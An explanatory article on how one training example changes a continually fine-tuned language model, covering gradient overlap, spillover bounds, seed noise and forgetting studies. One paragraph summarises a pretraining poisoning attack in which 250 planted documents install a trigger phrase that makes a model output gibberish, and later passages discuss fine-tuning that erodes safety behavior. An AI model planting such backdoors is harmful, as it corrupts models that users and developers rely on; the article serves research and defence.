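# How Much One Training Example Can Change a Continually Fine-Tuned Model

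## What does it mean for one example to change a model?

Continual fine-tuning means repeatedly training a language model after its first release, with each round starting from the model the last round produced. All users share the same model, so a single training example can in principle change the answers they all get next. This change is hard to measure because researchers use "one example" to describe several quite different experiments, and because two training runs on the same data usually produce different models anyway.

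### How training changes a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by picking likely tokens one after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. For ordinary text, the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus supplies a slope for each weight: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

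new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. Most language models are trained with a rule that also keeps running averages of past gradients, so an example has some effect on later steps too.

Training usually groups examples into a batch and combines their gradients, so each example contributes only a share of the model's update. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured that share for a small model trained on 256 rows of text per batch. Replacing one row, 0.39% of the text, changed the combined gradient by a little over 2% of its size. The change was larger than 0.39% because gradients from different rows point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged.

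Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set. It can change all the weights, but a very common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 represents the change as the product of two thin tables that together hold about 131,000 numbers. The developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it, which means adding the product to the original table. Either way, the developer will usually save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, to compare or return to later.

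In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran a small-scale version of continual fine-tuning. They taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it into the model's weights before training the next one on the altered weights.

### Learning that leaves the weights alone

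Much of what looks like learning in an AI product involves no training. The simplest case is text in the prompt. When O'Neill and colleagues asked the original model about their invented facts, it got 4% of the answers right under lenient grading. With the relevant fact pasted in front of the question, it got 91% right with no change to its weights. The effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt.

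Stored memory extends this across sessions by having software save notes and insert them into later prompts. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan and Taylor (2026) gave models with fixed weights a growing store of rules distilled from earlier tasks, and success rates rose as the store filled. When two models each read the store the other had built, both scored higher than they did without memory, because the learning was in the text. Document retrieval works similarly, but the software searches a collection of documents and inserts the passages that seem relevant. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) notes that both kinds of system expand an external store and leave the model's parameters (its weights) fixed.

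A bad note in a shared memory can mislead many users, but an operator can undo the mistake by finding the note and deleting it. A merged weight update has no single entry to delete, because the change is spread over weights that the model also uses for everything else.

One reason to update the weights is that prompts have limited room, and the model must process their contents again for every answer. According to *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), writing to the weights takes the most resources but gives the most stable recall, while writing to the prompt takes the fewest and is the most volatile. The gain from adding weight updates can be small. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 109 tasks in programming, databases and similar settings. Replaying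 past attempts in the prompt raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates brought it to 51.6%. This result comes from one fairly small model on short streams of tasks, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) concludes that the need for weight updates depends on how the environment changes. Because a product can improve through its prompt alone, a report that it "learned" from its users does not establish that anyone trained it.

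### Four things people mean by "one example"

In the simplest case, the model sees the example once, in a single batch. Speck and Shepard tested this by training small models from scratch for 9,536 steps and, at step 200, replacing one of the batch's 256 rows with one containing a 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage assigned its tokens roughly 4% higher probability, in relative terms, than models that had seen a different passage in the same place. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. A single step can also have no visible effect even when it trains only on the new material. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), the model answered as it had before after one weight-update step on a new fact.

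Other experiments repeat one example many times. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, put a short text into one row of an eight-row batch and kept it there for 20 to 40 consecutive batches. If dose is the text's share of each batch multiplied by the number of batches, their text had 640 to 1,280 times the dose of Speck and Shepard's row. The models and learning rates differ, so that ratio is only a rough guide, but we shouldn't expect the two experiments to show effects of similar size. Sun and colleagues could already see their main pattern after only three presentations spaced twenty batches apart. Training on one fact can also involve many examples. In the better-performing version of O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, each fact came as 24 differently worded examples.

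The phrase "one example" is least literal in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and the gradient step makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6% using a single problem. They copied the problem until it filled a batch of 128 rows and had the model write eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 answers per step. After 1,400 steps the model had trained on more than 1.4 million of its own answers, which kept changing during training. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one mathematics problem, and its title could also be misread to mean that the model trained on only one piece of text.

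The last case is a few examples inside a much larger training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data of models with up to 13 billion weights. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but they made it produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents. That failure, and the fact that all 250 documents trained the same behavior, are reasons not to extrapolate to a single document.

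### The counterfactual effect

What all these experiments are after is a comparison between two models, one trained with the example and one trained without it, all else equal. The difference between them is the example's counterfactual effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give a convenient notation. Each training example *i* gets an importance weight *w*ᵢ that multiplies its loss, so *w*ᵢ = 1 includes the example and *w*ᵢ = 0 leaves it out. (These importance weights have nothing to do with the weights inside the model.) If *A* is the whole training procedure and φ is some measurement of the finished model, then

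effect of example *i* = φ(*A*(data with *w*ᵢ = 1)) − φ(*A*(data with *w*ᵢ = 0))

Computing this directly means training twice, which is why researchers often turn to estimates such as influence functions.

An example can have a large effect under one choice of φ and none under another. Three quantities cover most of what a developer would want to know. Size is the change on the example itself, measured by how much more likely the model has become to reproduce the passage or give the trained answer. Spillover is the change on inputs that the training was not meant to affect. Persistence is how much of either change remains after later training.

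Sun and colleagues' experiment separately measures how much a model learns a text and how much that text affects its predictions in unrelated contexts. One of their texts ends by claiming that people associate joy with the color vermilion. The memorization score divides the probability of "vermilion" after training by its probability before training, given the words before it in the text. The priming score is the same ratio for unrelated openings, such as a sentence about the color of sand. Both scores also reflect training on the other seven rows of each batch. A strict counterfactual would compare the model with one that had trained on ordinary text in the eighth row.

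How well an example's effect persists depends on the training that follows it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact had been taught in varied wordings. A follow-up experiment showed that the difference came from whether the later facts came as repeated statements or in varied wordings; how the earlier fact had been taught made no clear difference.

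### Why identical data can give different models

"All else equal" is a demanding condition because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a new adapter. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model.

Very small disturbances during training can change the finished model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight in an image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent, then trained as before. Across many such runs, the finished models varied about as much as models trained from different random starting weights. Their accuracy was nearly the same, but models that differed only in random details of this kind disagreed on about one test image in ten. Kwok, Altıntaş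 and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, find that this sensitivity falls quickly after the earliest phase of training, so fine-tuning should be less sensitive because it starts from a model already past that phase.

Even so, fine-tuning results vary with the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, compared training sets for a model meant to reason in Greek before running one configuration with three different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread exceeded every effect of data or method they had been interpreting. Safety measurements also vary. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions and measured the share of unsafe requests they then fulfilled. In the most extreme case, it was 73% or 82% depending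 on the seed.

This is a serious obstacle to measuring the effect of a single example. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs per condition to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 0.1-point effect from one example would take about 40,000 runs per condition. Three seeds give only a crude estimate of the noise, but no plausible correction would make that many runs practical.

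One way around the problem is to fix the seed and every other source of randomness. Speck and Shepard did this with paired models that were bit-for-bit identical until the step that introduced the new row, so the row caused every later difference. But training is so sensitive that causing a difference means little. The weights of each pair ended up 44% as far apart as those of two models with different seeds. A row of random keyboard characters moved them just as far apart as fluent prose did, so most of that distance evidently had nothing to do with the text's meaning.

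Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish an example's effect on one particular model, with the randomness of its training held fixed, from its average effect over many seeds. An engineer tracing a fault in a released model needs to know the first. The second is the better guide to what similar examples will do in future updates, and measuring it requires either repeated runs or a test aimed closely at the example's content, where even a small effect can stand out.

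### Why repeated updates raise the stakes

These difficulties also arise outside continual fine-tuning, but frequent updates make each one worse. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that recent systems already update persistent weights during deployment. An operator who did so daily would release 365 models a year, normally with only one training run for each. Without runs using other seeds, the operator couldn't tell whether a lower score was due to damage or luck.

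*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests and red-team reviews (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), all of which describe one specific file. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a different file, so someone has to check whether the old results still hold, and testing has trouble keeping up with the changes.

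Faults also carry over, since each update starts from the model the last one produced. Hou and colleagues warn that each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established, and that the erosion can be too slight to notice at any one release. For example, a method by Liu and colleagues periodically rounds a model's weights again to a coarse grid. After one such step, the model's scores on four test suites changed by between −2.0 and +1.3 points, each within one standard error, so a check of that release alone would have found no problem. But all five such steps produced losses, and the pooled average loss was 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.24.

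A fault found late also takes a lot of work to undo. If a harmful example entered ten updates ago, the cleanest fix is to return to the checkpoint before that example and rerun all ten updates without it, which produces another untested model.

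## Why does training on one example move answers to other questions?

A language model computes all its answers with the same weights, so a gradient step that corrects one answer also shifts the numbers that determine others. How far another answer moves depends on how similarly it and the corrected answer respond to changes in the weights. A short formula gives the amount for a single small step.

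### The gradient-overlap rule

Take a model whose output for an input *x* is one number, *f*(*x*), and train it toward a target *y*. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the output is simply the error, *e* = *f*(*x*) − *y*. Write *g*(*x*) for the list of slopes that tell how much *f*(*x*) would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient of the loss is this list multiplied by the error, so a gradient step with learning rate η gives

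change in weights = −η × *e* × *g*(*x*)

Now consider a different input, *x*′. If the step is small, each weight's movement changes *f*(*x*′) by that movement times the weight's slope for *x*′. Adding this up over all the weights gives

change in *f*(*x*′) ≈ −η × [*g*(*x*′) · *g*(*x*)] × *e*

The dot means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. The sum is the overlap of the two gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, or tangent kernel. (A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are.) The rule is first-order, meaning it treats the model as a straight line near its current weights.

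If the overlap is positive, the output on *x*′ moves the same way as the output on *x*; if it is negative, the output on *x*′ moves the opposite way, and if it is zero, the output doesn't change. Whether a change helps depends on the right answer to *x*′. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) accordingly sorts pairs of training examples into interchangeable, orthogonal, and contradictory pairs. In an interchangeable pair, keeping one example would be enough. In an orthogonal pair, neither example has much effect on the other, and in a contradictory pair, learning one lowers the model's confidence on the other.

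A model with two weights illustrates the rule. Its output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second, so *g*(*x*) is *x*. The weights start at (1, 0), and the model trains once on the input (1, 1) with target 0 and learning rate 0.5. The output is 1, so the error is 1, and the step subtracts 0.5 from both weights, leaving (0.5, −0.5).

| Input | Overlap with (1, 1) | Output before | Output after |
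|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the trained input | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output for the trained input reaches its target, and the outputs for two untrained inputs move half as far. If 0 was the right answer for (0, 1), the step has created an error there. The output for (1, −1) uses both of the weights that moved but doesn't change, because the two movements cancel. So an engineer can't tell whether a step has changed an answer by checking which weights the answer relies on.

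### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Suppose the same example is in a batch of 256 and the other examples' gradients are all zero. Averaging divides the step by 256, so the output for the trained input moves from 1 to about 0.996, and the output for (1, 0) moves by about 0.002. In a real batch the other examples have gradients too, but with plain gradient descent their effects are added to this example's contribution, which remains 1/256 of what it would have been alone. In a batch of eight, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, each example's share is 32 times as large.

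The effect is proportional to the learning rate. Repeating the example adds to the effect, but by less each time, because each exposure (each time the example appears in a batch) leaves a smaller error for the next one to correct. In the batch of 256, each exposure removes 1/256 of the remaining error, so halving the error would take about 177 exposures. When the example was alone in its batch, one exposure removed the whole error, so a second would have no effect.

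None of these settings changes the ratio between the two movements. The output for (1, 0) moves half as far as the output for the trained input, whether the model takes one large step or a thousand small ones. A lower learning rate or a larger batch slows the spillover only by slowing the learning, and the output for (1, 0) still reaches 0.5 once the model has fully learned the example.

Surprise affects the update through the error term, which for a language model's correct token is the predicted probability minus 1. A token the model gave 99% has an error of size 0.01, while a token it gave 10% has an error of size 0.9, ninety times as large. But the error can't exceed 1 in size, so a one-in-a-million token pushes its own score barely harder than a one-in-a-hundred token does.

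The most common optimizer complicates this picture. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients, and moves the weight by

learning rate × (average gradient) ÷ √(average squared gradient)

*Adam* (2014) points out that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves this step unchanged, because the constant cancels. This makes it easier to choose a learning rate, but it weakens the protection that a large batch gives. If a weight matters for one rare example and has had a zero gradient at every earlier step, averaging over a batch of 256 divides the example's gradient by 256 but shrinks the top and bottom of the fraction equally. The weight then moves as far as it would have with a batch of one.

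A weight that no earlier example has affected can move unusually far. In this case *Adam* allows its largest step, which is the learning rate times (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the optimizer's two running averages decay. With the common values 0.9 and 0.999, that step is 3.2 times the learning rate. The weight then keeps moving, because *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes that the optimizer continues to apply updates between nonzero gradients. If no other example affects the weight, one exposure moves it about 32 times the learning rate in total.

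Most weights in a language model receive gradients from nearly every batch, which keeps the denominator in Adam's update large and one training example's share of the update small. The input-table entries for a rare token are a near exception, because they get a gradient only when that token appears. Adam also changes how much the effects of two examples overlap, because it takes relatively larger steps on weights whose past gradients were small. Two examples that barely interact under plain gradient descent may therefore interact more under Adam, or less.

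### The rule in a language model

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the single overlap becomes a table of overlaps, called the tangent kernel. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) write the change in the log-probabilities on another input as the product of the negative learning rate, an adjustment for probabilities summing to one, the tangent kernel, and the error. For a whole answer, they add up the contributions of its tokens.

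A small network that reads handwritten digits illustrates the rule. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" on other images of 4s, as intended. It also raises the probability of "4" on images of 9s that look similar, but has little effect on dissimilar digits. Over many training steps these small changes add up, so when the network reads a 4, it gives noticeably more probability to 9 than to most other wrong digits.

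Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples over several passes, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of any one example. They tracked the probability of various answers to 500 of the training questions. The probability of the trained answers rose throughout. The probabilities of rephrased answers and of unrelated but grammatical sentences rose slightly and then fell, while those of shuffled versions of the trained answers only fell. This fits the rule, since ordinary English sentences have some overlap with one another and scrambled ones have very little. The later declines occur because probabilities must sum to one. As the trained answer keeps gaining probability, the alternatives must lose it overall, and the shrinking error no longer pushes them up enough to compensate.

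One kind of untrained answer to question A became steadily more probable, namely the correct answer to another training question, B. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how fine-tuning strengthens hallucinations in which the model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. The experiment supports the mechanism, although a higher probability for a whole wrong answer doesn't mean that the model will often produce it. The next section returns to a related effect, the priming that Sun and colleagues scored.

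Overlap also occurs on a smaller scale, between near-synonyms. The final layer of a language model scores each token by comparing the model's internal state with a vector for that token. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) reports that in one small model the vectors for "longing" and "yearning" had a similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. Moving the internal state toward "longing" therefore raises the score of "yearning" by 85% as much. In some of the paper's ten hand-picked sentences, the loss fell steadily but the right word never overtook its rival. In others, the right word's lead jumped within a single gradient step. The jumps also occurred with the token vectors frozen, so Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute them to the conversion of scores into probabilities. The first-order rule describes smooth changes in scores, but a user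 may see no difference until one more small change gives a different word the highest score.

Some training methods push down answers that people disliked, which can also lower the probability of other answers. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and one training step pushes down the third. If the step is applied directly to the answers' scores with a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. The second answer has lost two-fifths of its probability although nobody rated it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove for simple classifiers that pushing down an answer always raises whichever other answer was most probable and tends to lower the unlikely ones. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable.

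The same pattern appeared in language models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Nearly all the tracked answers lost probability, often including the preferred ones. Probability moved to the text formed by the model's own top choice at each token, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training against a rejected answer can therefore reinforce tendencies unrelated to the reason it was rejected.

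### When spillover is unavoidable

The two-weight model suggests that, in general, if the weight change needed to learn an example also alters the outputs on other inputs, the model can't learn the example without altering those outputs. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. They consider a pretrained model fine-tuned on a few examples, and an evaluation population of separate inputs whose outputs were meant to stay the same. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on that population.

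The key quantity is tangent-space overlap. The gradients of the fine-tuning examples' outputs, together with all their combinations, form a set of directions in which the weights can move, called the fine-tuning tangent space. For each direction, one can calculate how strongly a movement of fixed length would change the evaluation outputs. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the strength for the least disruptive direction available. If γ is above zero, no direction in the tangent space leaves the evaluation population alone. The theorem then gives

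spillover ≥ constant × (γ × *R* ÷ σ)²

where *R* is the combined size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples and σ is the most that a unit of weight movement can change the outputs on those examples. (The original also includes a factor for the scale of the outputs, which one can set to 1.)

The proof works like the small example. To remove errors of size *R*, the weights must move a distance of at least about *R*/σ. Gradient descent moves them almost entirely within the tangent space, and each unit of movement there changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ. The rest of the proof shows that curvature is too weak to cancel this change.

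With one example and one output, there is only one direction to consider, and the linear case reduces to the ratio from earlier. The spillover is half the squared error times the average of (overlap of *x*′ with *x* ÷ overlap of *x* with itself)². For the input (1, 0), this gives ½ × 1 × (½)² = 0.125, the same as the step in the table produced. For (1, −1), it gives zero.

The theorem assumes squared loss, whereas language models normally train on the log-probability of tokens. It also assumes plain gradient descent that continues until the model fits the fine-tuning examples. There must be few examples compared with the number of weights, and the starting errors must be small enough for the model to behave almost linearly throughout. The bound weakens as examples are added, because γ describes the least disruptive direction. Even a single example can weaken it in a language model, since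 a 100-token answer involves a separate output for every vocabulary entry at every position. With millions of directions, at least one may disturb almost nothing, so the guaranteed minimum could be tiny even when the actual spillover is large.

Keeping the weights close to where they started does not necessarily prevent large spillover. When Awasthi and colleagues penalized movement away from the pretrained weights, the weights moved substantially less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large. The penalty shortens the step without choosing a less disruptive direction. It can still reduce spillover by preventing the model from fully learning the example. In a linear model, learning half the correction would cut the squared spillover to a quarter, but half the original error would remain. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* also finds that models that have moved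 comparable distances can differ in how well they keep their broad abilities.

Awasthi and colleagues tested linear models and simple non-linear ones, but no language models. The most elaborate had a single attention layer with a small network on top. In the main test, they pretrained each model on two populations of artificial inputs, changed the labels of 32 examples from one population, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured how much its outputs changed on the other population. Each population lay near six directions in the input space. As the number of shared directions increased from zero to six, the average squared change rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model.

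In another test, the spillover grew as the second population moved farther from the fine-tuning examples. This shows that distant inputs can still be affected, but the test increased distance by making the inputs larger. In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, so outputs for larger inputs change more under any step that affects them at all.

### How far the straight-line picture holds

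The one-step rule and the spillover theorem both depend on the model's outputs changing almost linearly with its weights, which is only partly true of real fine-tuning. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights using LoRA and compared its predictions with those of a linear approximation. Pulling the weights toward their starting values during training brought the two sets of predictions closer. On one grammar task, a moderate pull cut the gap between the predicted probabilities by about a third, from 0.210 to 0.138, with almost no loss of accuracy. A stronger pull halved the gap but lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. They also note earlier results in which ordinary fine-tuning did not behave linearly.

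Curvature can create overlap that was absent at the start of training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes fine-tuning that starts almost at right angles to the weight directions on which a model's safe behavior depends. A first-order check would not detect a problem, but each step changes the next gradient, and the path can bend toward those directions. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage in early training grows at least as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time could multiply the damage by sixteen.

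Their main experiments tested overlap but did not time this growth. They fully fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and scored how much each weight change overlapped with the safety-sensitive directions. Datasets that made the models more harmful generally had higher scores, with one clear exception. With LoRA, the relationship was not clear. These results fit the idea that overlap matters, but they cover whole datasets and don't show that anyone could calculate the effect of one example in advance.

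The overlap may also be hard to avoid. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) examined five open models and found that the weight directions that strengthen safe behavior also strengthen useful behavior. A developer who blocked all changes along those directions would probably block much of the intended learning too.

### An upper limit, and why it says little about large networks

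The spillover theorem gives a minimum. Research on algorithmic stability gives a maximum by asking how different a trained model could be if one of its *n* training examples were swapped for another. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a simple limit for convex losses. A loss is convex if, as a function of the weights, it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. If training uses one randomly chosen example per step and the learning rate is small enough, then for any input

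expected difference in loss ≤ (2*L*² ÷ *n*) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps)

Here *L* is an upper limit on the size of any example's loss gradient. With a constant learning rate η, the *n* cancels and the bound becomes 2*L*²η per exposure. If *L* is 1, η is 0.01 and each example has three exposures, swapping one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most 0.06.

The gradient-overlap rule explains this number. Two gradients no larger than *L* have an overlap of at most *L*², so one step can change the loss on another input by at most about η*L*². The factor of 2 comes from swapping examples, which removes one example's step and adds another's. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), two models that take a step on the same example never move farther apart, so later training can't amplify the original difference. The limit doesn't conflict with the spillover theorem,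 because the theorem concerns examples that the model has fully learned, and a few small exposures usually leave most of the error in place.

Large neural networks have non-convex losses, so two slightly different models can move apart even when they train on the same example. Their difference can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ηβ per step, where η is the learning rate and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. If ηβ is 0.01, a thousand steps could multiply the original difference by about 21,000, which is too large for the limit to be useful. Hardt and colleagues recover a usable limit for non-convex losses by shrinking the learning rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken. An operator who keeps updating a model at a constant learning rate doesn't meet that condition.

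Actual networks diverge less than in this worst case. Hardt and colleagues trained several image classifiers and a small language model twice each, using the same random seed but swapping one example. The distance between the two copies' weights grew less than proportionally with training time, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues call their bounds pessimistic. When they forced the swapped example into the first training step, the copies could separate much faster, most visibly in the network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

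## How far does one newly learned text spread, and how long does it last?

Two studies of how a single text changes a language model seem to conflict. Speck and Shepard found a slight effect that they could no longer detect by the end of training. Sun and colleagues found that one short, made-up text could change what a model wrote about sand, water and human skin. Speck and Shepard's text appeared in a single batch, while Sun and colleagues' text appeared in at least twenty in their main experiments. That explains a good part of the difference, but the two groups also trained differently and measured different things at different times.

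### A single exposure, measured directly

Speck and Shepard trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, running four models with each of eight random seeds. At step 200, three of the four received a replacement row of training data, and the fourth, called the twin, kept the ordinary one. The replacement rows differed only in a 194-token passage. One passage was a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr during the Beatles' 1964 tour, another was an invented account of a Beatles pianist named Gizmo Harrington, and the third was random keyboard characters. From then on, all four models trained on the same data.

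Speck and Shepard tested whether a model had learned the Harrington passage by comparing it with the model that had received the Nicol passage instead, and they tested the Nicol passage the same way. This comparison cancels whatever the two replacement rows had in common. Fifty steps after the exposure, the loss on the Harrington passage was 0.039 nats per token lower in the model trained on it. For the Nicol passage, the difference was 0.044 nats per token. In all eight seeds, the loss on each passage was lower in the model trained on that passage.

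A nat is the unit of loss when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. When the loss on a token falls by *d* nats, the token's probability is multiplied by *e*ᵈ, so a fall of 0.039 nats is the gain of roughly 4% mentioned earlier. Over 194 tokens the gains add up to about 7.5 nats, which makes the whole Harrington passage roughly 1,900 times as likely as before. Nobody using the model would notice, because any particular passage of that length is so unlikely to begin with. Even at the end of training, the models' loss on ordinary unseen text was about 3.2 nats per token, which gives a 194-token passage a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷⁰.

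At the final step the two differences were +0.0095 and −0.0093 nats, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.025 nats for the Harrington passage and 0.079 for the Nicol passage. The early Harrington effect was 1.6 times its threshold, so the study would almost certainly have detected it if it had lasted at full strength. The early Nicol effect was only about half its threshold, so it could have lasted undiminished without being detected. The evidence that the effect faded therefore comes mainly from one invented paragraph, the Harrington passage, and even there an effect half its original size could easily have been missed.

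An engineer who compares a model only with a copy that missed the update could mistake general drift for learning of a particular text. At the final step, one group of models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had not been trained on, more than either of the early effects. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to drift shared by all the models that received a replacement row.

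### Why the weights moved so far and the predictions so little

A model and its twin ended up 44.1% as far apart as two models with different seeds, but that distance doesn't show whether they behaved differently. To find out, Speck and Shepard blended the two models' weights in 21 proportions and measured each blend's loss on unseen text. The barrier is the most that the blend's loss rises above a straight line between the two original models' losses. A low barrier suggests that the two models lie in the same region of low loss, and a high one means that a region of higher loss separates them.

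The barrier between models with different seeds was 4.93 nats. Some blends of those models had a loss near 8.1 nats, so they had lost most of their ability to predict text. The barrier between a model and its twin was 0.148 nats, or 3.0% as high. Training with the replacement row had led to a different point in the same low-loss region.

The model has 124 million weights, which can change considerably without changing its predictions much. The timing is further evidence that the distance between the two models' weights did not reflect how much of the text the model retained. Fifty steps after the exposure, when the Harrington passage had a measurable effect, the model and its twin were 1.38 units apart. At the end, when the effect was undetectable, they were 236.9 units apart. An estimate of the example's influence based on this distance would have grown more than a hundredfold while the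 effect was fading.

The two percentages are not fully comparable. Two networks can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order. This exaggerates the distance between seeds, so 44.1% is a lower bound. The barrier between seeds also has a practical ceiling, because uniform guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. The barrier measures average loss on general text, so a change confined to one subject could leave it low.

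### How fast a single exposure fades

Speck and Shepard kept no checkpoints between steps 299 and 5,049, so their experiment can't show when the effect disappeared. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured the fading more closely, although without twins. They trained a model with 100 million weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, with no repeats. At saved checkpoints, they compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on text it had not yet seen.

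In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of seen text peaked about 0.15 billion tokens after exposure and had mostly gone after somewhere between 1 and 5 billion. The curve looked the same for checkpoints taken after 20 billion and 500 billion tokens, which suggests that further training did not make the model retain individual texts longer. Speck and Shepard's first measurement, only 13 million tokens after exposure, may have preceded the peak. Their final measurement came about 2.4 billion tokens after exposure, so the two studies agree reasonably well.

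Zuo and colleagues also saw a sign of forgetting when they repeated data. They cycled through a dataset of 4 billion tokens in a fixed order, and the loss fell as quickly as it did with fresh text. Apparently the model had forgotten enough of each passage between repetitions to learn about as much from it as from new text.

These results are averages, and an average effect near zero can still hide a detectable trace. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models assign higher probability to texts they saw later in training. The trend was clear across many texts, though individual texts were too noisy to show it. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about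 once in 100 million tries. So fine-tuning had not erased all evidence of the order in which the original models saw their data. But the correlation may come largely from texts near the end of pretraining, so we can't conclude that every early text had a lasting effect.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

When Speck and Shepard inserted their passages, the models had trained on only about 2% of their data and the learning rate was at its peak. A model in commercial use has already finished pretraining, and fine-tuning usually uses smaller batches and lower learning rates. Speck and Shepard also tried only one model size, one pair of prose passages and one moment of insertion, so their 0.04 nats is not an estimate of one example's effect during fine-tuning. The experiment does show that a single row among 256 can have a measurable, content-specific effect, and that weight distance is a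 poor measure of that effect.

The amount of later training may be the most important difference. In the experiment, 2.4 billion tokens of other text followed the exposure. An operator who updates a model every day might release it a few hundred steps after a given example, so users would receive a model closer to the one at step 249 than to the final one.

People who fine-tune models had seen signs of learning from one exposure several years earlier. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe training a model on three passes through a set of multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped abruptly between passes, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then from 0.5 to under 0.2, but barely changed during the second and third passes. The sudden drops suggest that the model had learned individual questions the first time it saw them, because a general improvement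 at science should have lowered the loss gradually. Howard and Whitaker at first suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same pattern with different software.

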